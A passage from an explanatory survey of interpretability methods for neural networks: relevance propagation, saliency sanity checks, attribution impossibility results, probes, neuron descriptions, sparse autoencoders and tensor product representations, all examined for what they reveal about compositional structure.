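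A few images with large sets can have a big effect on a network's average, because a set of 6 patches has only 62 smaller non-empty subsets, while a set of 12 has 4,094. Jiang and colleagues stress that the averages describe trends across thousands of images, and that any of the networks may use either strategy on a particular picture.

The study uses "compositional" to describe the joint use of patches, which differs from the word's meaning in linguistics. A network counts as more compositional the closer it comes to adding up evidence from separate patches. A network that added up evidence for wheels, windows and doors wherever they appeared would score highly, even if it couldn't tell a car from a pile of car parts. By the same measure, the way "not" combines with "good" would hardly count as compositional, because removing "not" reverses the answer. The study shows that networks with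 similar accuracy can combine parts differently, and that a small design change can shift them from one strategy to the other.

Nefdt recommended this kind of comparison between networks. Jiang and colleagues extended it by showing one network only the regions that mattered to another. Networks of the same type tended to rely on similar regions. The regions that mattered to older convolutional networks were usually enough for newer ones, but the reverse was less often true. The older networks may therefore use a subset of the features that newer ones use.

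### Relevance propagation in transformers

Applying relevance propagation to language models required new rules, mainly because of attention. The basic rule assumes that a unit multiplies each input by a fixed weight. Attention multiplies information from other tokens by weights that the model calculates from the text, so a rule for attention has to divide relevance between the information and the weights.

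Early methods either stopped before reaching the input or simplified the network. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used relevance propagation to score attention heads but didn't continue back to the words. In 2022 Ameen Ali and colleagues traced outputs back to words but treated the attention weights as constants. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also left out the blocks of ordinary units that follow attention in each layer.

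Treating attention weights as constants is a serious limitation for studying composition. In "the student chose the class because it was easy", propagation with constant weights can trace an output back to "class" through the vector for "it", but assigns no relevance to the calculation that connected "it" to "class" rather than "student". That calculation may be where the model determines which parts belong together.

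AttnLRP, a method that Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, passes relevance through the attention weights as well. It also takes little computation. The version in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), a study of forecasting models, multiplies each input by a modified gradient, which takes a single backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) makes the approach less dependent on the architecture by following the record of basic operations that deep-learning software keeps when it runs a model.

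Word order is another problem. "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" contain the same words, so a model can distinguish them only by using information about position. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) argues that relevance propagation for transformers had neglected this information and should assign scores to positions too. Such scores could show that position mattered to an output, but not that the model used it to work out who loves whom. Researchers also still question whether the scores for words are right. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines cases where these scores differ from the effect of removing one part of the input at a time.

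## What input tracing cannot show about the inside

A heatmap can look convincing even if it has little to do with what a network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that heatmaps from some attribution methods closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness in a picture without using a neural network. The paper then tested whether heatmaps depend on the network they are supposed to explain.

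### Replacing the learned weights

In the first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They did this in 17 steps on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, starting with the layers nearest the output. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess the labels of new pictures. A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change in both tests.

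The plain gradient, which scores each pixel by how much a small change in it would affect the output, changed substantially when the weights were randomised. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same heatmap even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several steps of randomisation, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, soon became unrelated to the original signs. The outline survives because this method multiplies a quantity that depends on the network by the pixel's difference from the baseline. When the baseline and the background are both black, the background always scores zero and the object stands out, whatever the network has learned.

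*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) reported a bug in the original code that had kept the guided backpropagation heatmaps the same for early layers. In their own tests, the heatmaps still didn't change when they randomised the last layer. That layer turns the network's features into a decision, so a heatmap that doesn't depend on it can't explain why the network chose one answer over another.

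### How the later layers drop out

Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in several versions of relevance propagation, and traced it to a rule that passes relevance only to inputs that raised a unit's activation. Under this positive-only rule, going back through a layer means multiplying the relevance by a matrix Z⁺ with no negative entries. For a network of n layers:

input scores = Z₁⁺ Z₂⁺ … Zₙ⁺ × (relevance at the output)

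Repeated multiplication can make different relevance distributions converge. Suppose each layer has two units. The first passes 80% of its relevance back to the first unit of the layer below and 20% to the second, while the second passes back 30% and 70%. If the relevance for "cat" starts at the first unit and the relevance for "dog" at the second, their distributions are very different one layer down. After ten layers, the first unit has 60.04% of the relevance for "cat" and 59.94% of the relevance for "dog", so the two heatmaps would look identical.

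Sixt and colleagues proved that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1 as the number of matrices grows. The proof assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. A rank-1 matrix has the form cγᵀ, where c and γ are vectors, and multiplying it by any relevance vector v gives

(cγᵀ)v = (γᵀv)c

The result is always a multiple of c. The later layers can change only its size and sign, and researchers remove the size when they scale the scores to draw a heatmap.

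Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the theorem doesn't show how strong the effect is in practice. Sixt and colleagues measured it on 200 pictures with three networks. For the affected methods, the heatmaps for the correct answer and a random answer were almost identical, with a similarity score close to 1. Other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. When the researchers sent two random relevance vectors backwards through the networks, most of the modified methods brought them into almost perfect alignment. The positive-only rule did so even in a network with six layers.

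The basic rule of relevance propagation avoided the problem, as did DeepLIFT, which compares the input with a reference input and lets positive and negative relevance mix. When Sixt and colleagues removed the mixing from DeepLIFT, it failed like the others. The combination of rules that Kohlbrenner and colleagues recommended partly solved the problem. With these rules, the final layers could make a broad region of the heatmap brighter or dimmer but couldn't change the details within it.

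Leila Arras and colleagues used the positive-only rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. The heatmaps highlighted the object each question was about, and the researchers suggested that the rank-1 problem might matter only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, later trained a similar network, which answered 93.47% of its questions correctly, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmap changed when the question changed, but a wrong answer of the same type as the right one, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", produced the same heatmap.

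The network combines a representation of the question with the visual features partway through, so the question affects the activations that the rule uses. The heatmap can therefore highlight the right object without depending on how the final layers get from that object to the answer. An investigator who treats it as evidence that the network put together the meaning of the question is relying on a heatmap that leaves out this last step.

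### Objections to the randomisation test

Several researchers who developed relevance propagation criticised the randomisation test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) compared the randomisation test with one that blurs parts of a picture and checks whether the parts with the highest scores affect the output most. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation did better on the blurring test than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of their ranking on the randomisation test.

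Binder and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. First, random noise does extremely well on the randomisation test because two noisy heatmaps have almost nothing in common, so a method can improve its score by being noisier. Second, randomising the top layers leaves part of the network's processing intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't either, so a faithful heatmap should give the grass a low score both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry activations around a layer. In one of these, the outputs for 1,000 classes still correlated with the original outputs after the researchers randomised a layer.

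Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of pictures. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a heatmap of a random network may highlight the digit because there is nothing else to highlight. They designed tasks that require a trained network to ignore part of the picture. In one task, the network was given pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and had to name the item from a particular group. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network was random, but only the espresso after training. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this version of the test, and Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test might be too weak to tell methods apart.

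These objections show that the randomisation test can't rank attribution methods, but the rank-1 problem remains. The comparison between right and wrong answers used intact networks, so it didn't depend on randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld's result doesn't show that guided backpropagation takes account of the last layers, because they compared trained networks with networks in which no layer had the training.

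Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model, found that the heatmaps changed greatly, and took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because heatmaps of random noise would also have changed greatly.

### A theory that allows any explanation

Relevance propagation also had a mathematical justification, deep Taylor decomposition. It compares the input x to a layer with a nearby "root point" x̃, usually one at which the quantity to be explained is zero. If the slope w is the same at both points, each input's score is

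Rᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

The scores depend on the choice of root point. Take a unit that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and has inputs of 3 and 1, so its output is 4. Its slope is 1 for both inputs, and there are many points at which the sum is zero:

| Root point | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 |

One version of the method uses the first of these points, and another uses the second because it is closest to the input. Sixt and Landgraf found no principled way to choose. They proved that if the root points in a deep network stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the method reduces to multiplying the gradient by the difference between the input and its root point. They also proved that if the root points move with the input, the way they move affects the scores, and a suitable choice of root points can justify any explanation.

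The theory also requires the root point to be in the same region of constant slope as the input. Sixt and Landgraf checked this on a small random network with 1,000 inputs, and every rule they tried sometimes chose a point outside the region. Their critique means that a heatmap is no more credible for being derived from this theory, though it doesn't prove that any particular heatmap is wrong.

### When scores are no better than guessing

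Shapley values and integrated gradients have a firmer mathematical basis. Both are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. Both are also linear, meaning that if the inputs' effects simply add up, each input gets the score it would get on its own. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that these two properties can make the scores useless for predicting what a network would do if an input changed.

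Two functions illustrate the problem. One is f(x) = x, and the other, g(x), equals 3x up to x = ½ and 2 − x from there on. Both are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so completeness gives the input x = 1 a score of 1 in both cases. But raising x slightly from 1 increases f and decreases g, so the score doesn't determine which way the output will move.

The theorem generalises this to networks with many inputs. It has three conditions besides completeness and linearity:

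- The input in question can vary continuously around its actual value.
- The baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the investigator is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

Suppose an investigator uses the score to decide between two hypotheses, such as that the output rises with the input and that it falls. The test's specificity is how reliably it keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is how reliably it rejects the first when the second is true. Taking the worst case over all the possible models, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

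specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the network and tossed a coin would do just as well.

This worst case leaves open whether the scores mislead people about the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods such as the gradient sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

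Despite the theorem, the usual methods give the right answer for a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. Investigators can also change the input many times and observe the output, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tags. This can be slow. In one example, checking whether a network was sensitive to ten pixels took about 20,000 runs. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs with only two possible values, such as the words in the "not good" network, though it could apply to the continuous vectors that represent words in a language model.

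*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of another limit, for inputs that tend to occur together. Suppose "San" and "Francisco" nearly always appear together in the training texts, and two equally accurate networks rely on different words of the pair. A faithful ranking must put a different word first for each network, so a single ranking for both must either misdescribe one network or leave the words tied. This is a problem for researchers who try to use attribution scores to carry out Nefdt's proposal to look for what differently trained networks share.

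### The same outputs from different steps

Input tracing has a more basic limit for studying composition, which concerns the steps between input and output. If two networks give the same output for every input, a method that uses only inputs and outputs must give them the same scores, however different their steps are.

A second network could reproduce the outputs of the "not good" network like this:

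C = ReLU(good)
D = ReLU(good + not − 1)
output = C − 2D

For "good", C is 1 and D is 0, so the output is 1. For "not good", both are 1 and the output is −1. The output is 0 for "not" alone and when neither word is present. In this network, "good" always activates the same unit, and D reverses its effect when "not" is also present. In the first network, "not" switches off the unit for "good", and a separate unit handles the combination. An investigator who asks whether "good" makes the same contribution in both phrases should get different answers for the two networks.

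Shapley values can't show the difference because they depend only on the outputs with and without each word. They are therefore the same for both networks, as is the interaction between the words. The same limit applies to other methods that treat the network as a black box, such as covering parts of a picture and recording the change in output.

Integrated gradients give these two networks different scores, −0.5 and −0.5 for the first and −1 and 0 for the second. But the scores differ only because the networks have different outputs for fractional inputs, such as half of "not" and half of "good", which no sentence contains. If the outputs matched for those inputs too, the scores would be the same.

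In ReLU networks, the basic rule of relevance propagation scores each input by multiplying it by the output's slope with respect to that input. Two networks that compute the same function have the same slopes, so they get the same scores, apart from conventions at points where the slope is undefined. This is true even though the method computes the scores from the weights and activations of every layer.

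The positive-only rule can tell such networks apart, but not necessarily in a useful way. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) always has the same output as one that computes ReLU(2x₁) − ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), because ReLU(2x₁) is twice ReLU(x₁). If both inputs are 1, the rule gives them 1 each in the first network, but 4/3 and 2/3 in the second. The scores differ because of a redundant calculation that has nothing to do with meaningful parts.

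| Method | What the scores depend on | Can they differ when the function is the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Outputs with parts of the input removed | No |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes between the baseline and the input | No |
| Basic relevance propagation in ReLU networks | Slopes at the input | No |
| Positive-only relevance propagation | Individual weights and activations | Yes, but later layers may have little effect |

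An investigator can learn more by keeping the scores of the hidden units. For "not good", the basic rule gives the first network's units scores of 0 and −1, and the second network's units +1 and −2. The +1 shows that "good" still contributes positively in the second network, though the other unit outweighs it. This is evidence about the network's steps, but only for someone who already knows that unit C responds to "good". In a large network, nobody knows in advance what each unit responds to.

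### Explanations that are not meant to be complete

Whether these limits matter depends on the purpose of the explanation. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) defends explanations that neither describe the whole system nor match its actual computations. The argument concerns people who want to know whether a decision was justified, for instance because they might appeal. A judge might give a lenient sentence out of a belief that the offender is remorseful and a desire to help them reform. People can assess those reasons without knowing what happened in the judge's neurons.

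Zerilli builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance, which is predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An opponent can often narrow down a chess computer's next move by assuming it knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli argues that an explanation of an automated decision is often good enough if it cites something like beliefs and desires and tracks the system's behaviour.

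The second condition is harder to meet than it may seem. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that a positive score for income doesn't guarantee that a higher income would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. An explanation based on that score could make sense to the applicant and still fail to track what the system does.

Even an explanation that met both conditions wouldn't settle whether a network composes meanings. Evans's two speakers, one with a list and the other with a rule, could have the same beliefs about what every sentence means, so someone taking the intentional stance would treat them alike. The defence therefore can't be extended to claims about process compositionality, though this is no objection to Zerilli, who is concerned with justifying decisions.

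### Consistency as a substitute for an answer key

Researchers who do want to know about the process usually have no correct explanation to compare a heatmap with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose consistency as the next best thing. They first require each method to be consistent with itself. If d measures the distance between two cases and D the distance between their explanations, then for suitable thresholds:

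d(case 1, case 2) < ε ⇒ D(explanation 1, explanation 2) < δ
d(case 1, case 2) > ε′ ⇒ D(explanation 1, explanation 2) > δ′

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and different cases should get different ones, though Schuster and Boge allow occasional exceptions to the second condition. The same conditions apply to whole networks, where different methods with the same goal must agree about the same case but must not agree when the cases are different.

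Existing methods often fail to meet these requirements. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights, some heatmaps stayed the same, which Schuster and Boge count as a violation of the second condition. Schuster and Boge also cite a study in which adding a constant to every input changed several kinds of heatmap but not the network's prediction, which violates the first condition. Shapley values, integrated gradients and relevance propagation give different scores for "not good", which violates the requirement that methods agree.

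Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations can still be wrong. Their criteria depend on how researchers measure the distance between networks, and they suggest that comparing output probabilities will usually be enough. By that measure, the two "not good" networks are identical on every phrase they can receive, so a robust method would have to explain them in the same way, and a method that correctly described their different steps would fail. Schuster and Boge allow that some comparisons may also need to consider architecture, but these two networks have the same architecture, with two inputs and two hidden units. To tell them apart, researchers would need a measure based on what the units compute.

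## Reading parts from internal states

Two networks with identical outputs can have different activations, so researchers can look for meaningful parts in the activations themselves. To do this, they need a hypothesis about how a list of numbers could record who did what to whom. Paul Smolensky developed one of the most detailed, the tensor product representation, in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

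### Binding words to roles

A tensor product representation treats a structure as a set of fillers, such as words, that each occupy a role. In "dog bites man", "dog" is the agent, which does the biting, and "man" is the patient, which undergoes it. Every filler and every role has a vector, for example:

dog = (1, 0), man = (0, 1)
agent = (0.6, 0.8), patient = (0.8, −0.6)

Binding a word to a role means multiplying every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives a matrix. The matrix for "dog" as agent has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0), and the matrix for "man" as patient has the rows (0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6). The sum of these two matrices, with the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), represents "dog bites man" without the verb.

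To find the agent, multiply the matrix by the agent vector:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1
0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0

The result, (1, 0), is the vector for "dog". Multiplying by the patient vector gives (0, 1), the vector for "man". "Man bites dog" has the same two rows in the opposite order, so its agent comes out as "man". If the network only added the word vectors, both sentences would have the vector (1, 1).

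No single number in the matrix stands for "dog" or for "agent", but the same procedure recovers the parts of every such sentence, so the encoding is a case of van Gelder's functional composition. The recovery is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. Here the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so they can also serve as the reading vectors. Role vectors without these properties may need separate reading vectors.

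### Recurrent networks that copy, reverse and sort

Smolensky proposed the scheme as a way to design networks. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018), McCoy, Linzen and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks learn something similar on their own. They trained recurrent networks on 40,000 sequences of up to six digits. In each network, an encoder compressed the sequence into one vector, and a decoder produced the answer from that vector.

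They then trained a separate model to imitate the encoder's vectors. This model could produce only tensor products, followed by a linear transformation. The researchers specified the roles, such as a digit's position from the left, and the model learned vectors for the digits and roles. Finally, they gave the model's vectors to the original decoder, with no further training, and counted the correct answers:

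| Task | Roles: position from the left | Position from the right | Both positions | Same role for every digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sequence | 87% | 11% | 99% | 0% |
| Reverse it | 6% | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Alternate digits from the two ends | 27% | 18% | 99% | 0% |
| Sort the digits | 90% | 90% | 92% | 89% |

On the first three tasks, tensor products could capture the structure of the networks' vectors almost perfectly. Sorting doesn't depend on the original order. On that task, a model that ignored positions did almost as well as the others, which suggests that the networks had discarded most of the order.

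These results are more informative than Zadrozny's construction, which can make any assignment of meanings compositional, because a tensor product with fixed roles is a tight constraint. The imitation often failed when the researchers chose the wrong roles. It also failed with all six role schemes they tried on networks that read and wrote the sequences in both directions. Those networks had learned to copy less reliably, with 83% accuracy, so they may not have had a robust way to represent order. Alternatively, they may have used roles that nobody tested, or a different kind of structure.

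The evidence was weaker for four networks that encoded English sentences. McCoy and colleagues trained classifiers on the networks' vectors and checked whether the classifiers made the same predictions from the imitations. Imitations that ignored word order did about as well as structured ones in judging sentiment, paraphrase or similarity. Structure helped more in judging whether one sentence follows from another. For one network, agreement rose from 58% without positions to 76% with positions in a syntax tree. No role scheme worked well for Skip-thought, another of the four networks. McCoy and colleagues suggest that these networks mostly recorded which words were present, along with incomplete information about structure.

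### Probes for syntax and roles

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Recovering the agent from the "dog bites man" matrix uses the same kind of calculation, so a linear probe can read the parts of a tensor product.

John Hewitt and Christopher Manning used a probe in 2019 to look for syntax trees. In a dependency tree, links connect each word to the word it depends on. The sentence "the boy who put the note in the book fell" shows how the tree differs from word order. "Boy" and "fell" are eight places apart but directly linked, since the boy is what fell. "Book" and "fell" are neighbours, but on a common analysis they are three links apart, by way of "put" and "boy". Hewitt and Manning looked for a matrix B that would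 turn differences between word vectors into distances in the tree:

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between word i and word j

Here hᵢ is the network's vector for word i. The same matrix has to work for every sentence, including ones the probe wasn't trained on. For BERT, a transformer from 2018, the distances were accurate enough to recover about four-fifths of the links. Word vectors that ignored context gave much worse results. BERT's vectors therefore contain a lot of information about which words belong together, and a system would need that information to compose their meanings. But the distances don't show what a phrase means to the network, or whether the network combines words along the links.

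A probe can also score well by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this with control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Kitten" might always be 7 and "sleeps" always 3. Because the labels are random, a probe can get them right only by memorising which label goes with each word. If it does almost as well on these labels as on parts of speech, its success with parts of speech is weak evidence of how the network organises them. Hewitt and Liang therefore recommend looking at the difference between the two scores, which they call selectivity.

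In recent language models, probes can also identify who did what to whom. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They used groups of sentences that varied an entity's role and position independently, so that a probe couldn't identify the agent by picking the first noun. They also tested each probe on pairs of nouns it hadn't trained on. Linear probes on the full activations identified the role almost perfectly in all three models.

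The result was very different for a small part of the activations known as the workspace. Other researchers had identified it by finding, for each word in the vocabulary, a direction that tends to make the model more likely to produce that word. Probes that used only the workspace did worse than probes on a random part of the activations of similar size. More flexible probes were also tested to check that the failure wasn't due to using linear ones. An investigator who read only the workspace might see that a sentence was about a doctor, a lawyer and a treatment, but not who treated whom. Failing to find structure in one part of a network is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks it.

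### Logical descriptions of single neurons

Probes start from a property and look for it in the activations. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, worked in the other direction, starting from a neuron and searching for a description of what activates it. They studied 512 neurons in a network that classifies scenes, using photographs in which people had labelled the objects, parts and colours. For each neuron they marked the image regions with its highest 0.5% of activations, then scored possible descriptions by how well they matched those regions:

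IoU = (area in both) / (area in at least one)

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a neuron is active on 10 pixels, the label "water" covers 8, and 6 pixels are in both sets, the IoU is 6/12, or 0.5.

Earlier work had given each neuron a single label. Mu and Andreas combined labels with AND, OR and NOT, which produced descriptions like "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The best single label for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-label description raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the neuron responded to sports fields in general, though not to football fields. The average over all neurons rose from 0.059 to 0.099, so even with ten labels the overlap was only about a tenth of the combined area.

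Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things. In a second network, which predicted whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, many neurons followed crude rules. One was active when the first sentence contained the word "man" and the second didn't, and it pushed the network towards answering "contradiction". The neurons in this network that were easiest to describe tended to be active when it was less accurate.

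The logic in these descriptions comes from the researchers' search, and the network may not compute anything similar. A neuron that fits "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" might respond to a murky texture, without any earlier units for water, rivers or blue. The score also favours long descriptions. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) compared single labels with three-label descriptions in four image networks. The longer description had a higher IoU for nearly every neuron, but the single label was better for 38–56% of neurons when the measure was how often a neuron was active on the described thing when it appeared in a picture.

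A neuron's description also depends on which activations the researchers examine. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's activations into several ranges and found that the best description differed between ranges. Descriptions based on only the highest 0.5% of activations can therefore miss much of what a neuron responds to.

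The search also might not have found the best descriptions, because Mu and Andreas had saved time by extending only the ten best formulas at each length, which could discard the beginning of a better one. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) developed a search that is guaranteed to find the highest IoU among formulas up to a fixed length that add one label at a time. For each partial formula, it calculates the most that further labels could improve it, and discards the formula only if another is sure to do better. In the most complicated setting, the search took about an hour and a half per neuron, roughly as long as the original method.

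La Rosa and Gilpin found that the earlier kind of search had missed the best description for 9% of neurons in one network, 23% in another and 39% in a third. The improvements in IoU were small, typically from 0.073 to 0.077, but they could change how the labels combined. For one neuron, "(table OR sink) AND white" became "(white AND table) OR sink", so the sink no longer had to be white. Another neuron had two descriptions with exactly the same score:

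- (ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room
- (flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit

They differ only on ball pits in dining rooms, and the dataset had no pictures of those. Even the best possible score may therefore not determine how the parts combine.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic neurons are to be expected if networks use superposition, which means representing more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction that involves several neurons. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe it as a major obstacle to analysing neurons one at a time. Two neurons are enough to represent three concepts, p, q and r:

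p = (1, 0), q = (−0.5, 0.87), r = (−0.5, −0.87)

We can check whether a concept is present by multiplying each activation by the matching component of the concept's direction and adding the results. If only p is present, the activations are (1, 0). The readings are 1 for p and −0.5 for each of the other two, and a ReLU would turn the negative readings into 0. If p and q are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0.5 for each of them and about −1 for r. But if all three are present, the activations cancel to (0, 0), and the concepts can't be recovered. Superposition therefore works best when few concepts are present at once. The first neuron's activation depends on all three concepts, so no single label describes it.

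A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It works as follows:

1. It receives the activations x of one layer and computes a strength fᵢ for each item in a large dictionary, which usually has many more items than the layer has neurons. A ReLU keeps the strengths from being negative.
2. It rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the dictionary's directions: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ, where each dᵢ is the direction for one item and c is a constant.
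3. Training adjusts the strengths' weights, the directions and the constant to reduce the loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).
4. Researchers look at the texts or images in which an item is strongest, and name it.

The first term of the loss penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises using many items, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The directions have a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions. Researchers have used this method to find an item in a language model that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. However, training the autoencoder again can produce a different dictionary.

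This loss has no term that favours the smallest meaningful parts. Written as a single list, the matrix for "dog bites man" is (0.6, 0.8, 0.8, −0.6). Two different dictionaries can rebuild it exactly. One has the items "dog as agent" and "man as patient", each used with a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. The other has one item for the whole sentence, used with a strength of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41λ. The loss is therefore lower for the dictionary that treats the sentence as an indivisible unit.

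The limited size of the dictionary, however, favors items for parts over items for whole combinations. With 100 nouns, the dictionary needs 200 items to cover every noun in both roles, but 9,900 to cover every sentence with two different nouns. An autoencoder is therefore most likely to have single items for very common combinations. It may have these even if the network builds the combinations from parts, so an item for a whole phrase isn't evidence that the phrase has no parts in the network.

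### Separate items or shared parts

An autoencoder could represent word order by having separate items for "dog as agent" and "dog as patient", but its dictionary wouldn't show that both involve "dog". In the example, the directions for these two items are (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0, 0). They are at right angles, so they seem no more alike than the directions for "dog as agent" and "man as agent".

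McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, consider this a general weakness of methods that treat activations as a sum of separate concepts. If the concepts are just words, the sum loses their order. A separate concept for each word in each role would preserve the order, but a model would need an enormous number of concepts, and learning about "cats" as a subject wouldn't help it with "cats" as an object. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, add that the success of sparse autoencoders doesn't favour the view that activations are made of separate concepts. Autoencoders and linear probes that they derived from fitted tensor products performed about as well as the usual versions.

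Items that look separate can share parts, as in a model of the board game Othello. The model had learned to predict legal moves from records of games, without any information about the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, first used linear probes to read whether each square was empty, the current player's or the opponent's. The probes were 99% accurate and used 192 separate directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares.

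Lee and colleagues then trained a probe with a vector for each square, a vector for each state, and shared weights for combining them. It was also 99% accurate, with 56,582 parameters instead of the linear probes' 98,304. They could recover the linear probes' 192 directions from it, although they had trained the two kinds of probe independently. The squares and states are therefore good candidates for meaningful parts. But the researchers knew which parts to look for from the rules of Othello, and there is no agreed list of parts for English sentences.

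### Sentences in current language models

In 2026 McCoy and colleagues extended their method to seven language models, including GPT-OSS, a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2025. They looked for a representation of the whole sentence at the full stop, because it is the first token whose vector can include information from every word. They trained a new decoder to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. For simple sentences like "the spy helped the poet", the decoder made no mistakes with any of the models. It still made none when they replaced the vector with a tensor product of the three main words and the roles of subject, verb and object.

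For sentences with more varied grammar, tensor products based on word positions fitted much better than those based on grammatical roles. A vector that records which word came first, second and third has meaningful parts, but so does a written copy of the sentence. The result is therefore evidence of state compositionality, but not evidence that the model represents what the sentence means.

The decoder sometimes did better with the tensor-product imitations than with the model's own vectors. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy on the varied sentences rose from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues think the models' vectors contain a noisy version of the structure, which the tensor products make exact. But the tensor products could also supply details that were only faint in the model's vectors, because the researchers built them from the actual words of the sentence.

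Zhang and McCoy found that, for sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", tensor products explained over 90% of the variation in the vectors of models designed to represent sentences. For three general language models, tensor products explained over 60%, so a substantial part of the variation in those models may have some other source.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the models represent a word in a role systematically or as a separate unit. They fitted tensor products without any examples of certain pairs, such as "scientist" as a subject, and then tested them on sentences with those pairs. If a model had a separate code for each pair, the fitted structure could not predict the missing ones. At best, it could assign the leftover words to the leftover positions at random, which would be right one time in six with three missing pairs. The results were clearly better than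 chance for the full-stop vectors of all seven models. For GPT-OSS, they were also better than chance on logic, computer code and three grammatical tasks, but not on arithmetic.

This is the strongest observational evidence that language models build representations from reusable parts. It seems to conflict with the behavioural tests, in which networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often failed when it was an object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might have systematic representations only for combinations that appeared in its training. Their example is word2vec, an older method that stores one vector per word. Its vectors had regular relationships, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman" being close to "queen". But if "queen" had never appeared in training, its vector would not have fitted the pattern, because nothing in the method would have put it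 there. In the experiment with missing pairs, the pairs had probably appeared in the language models' own training data and were missing only from the data used to fit the structure.

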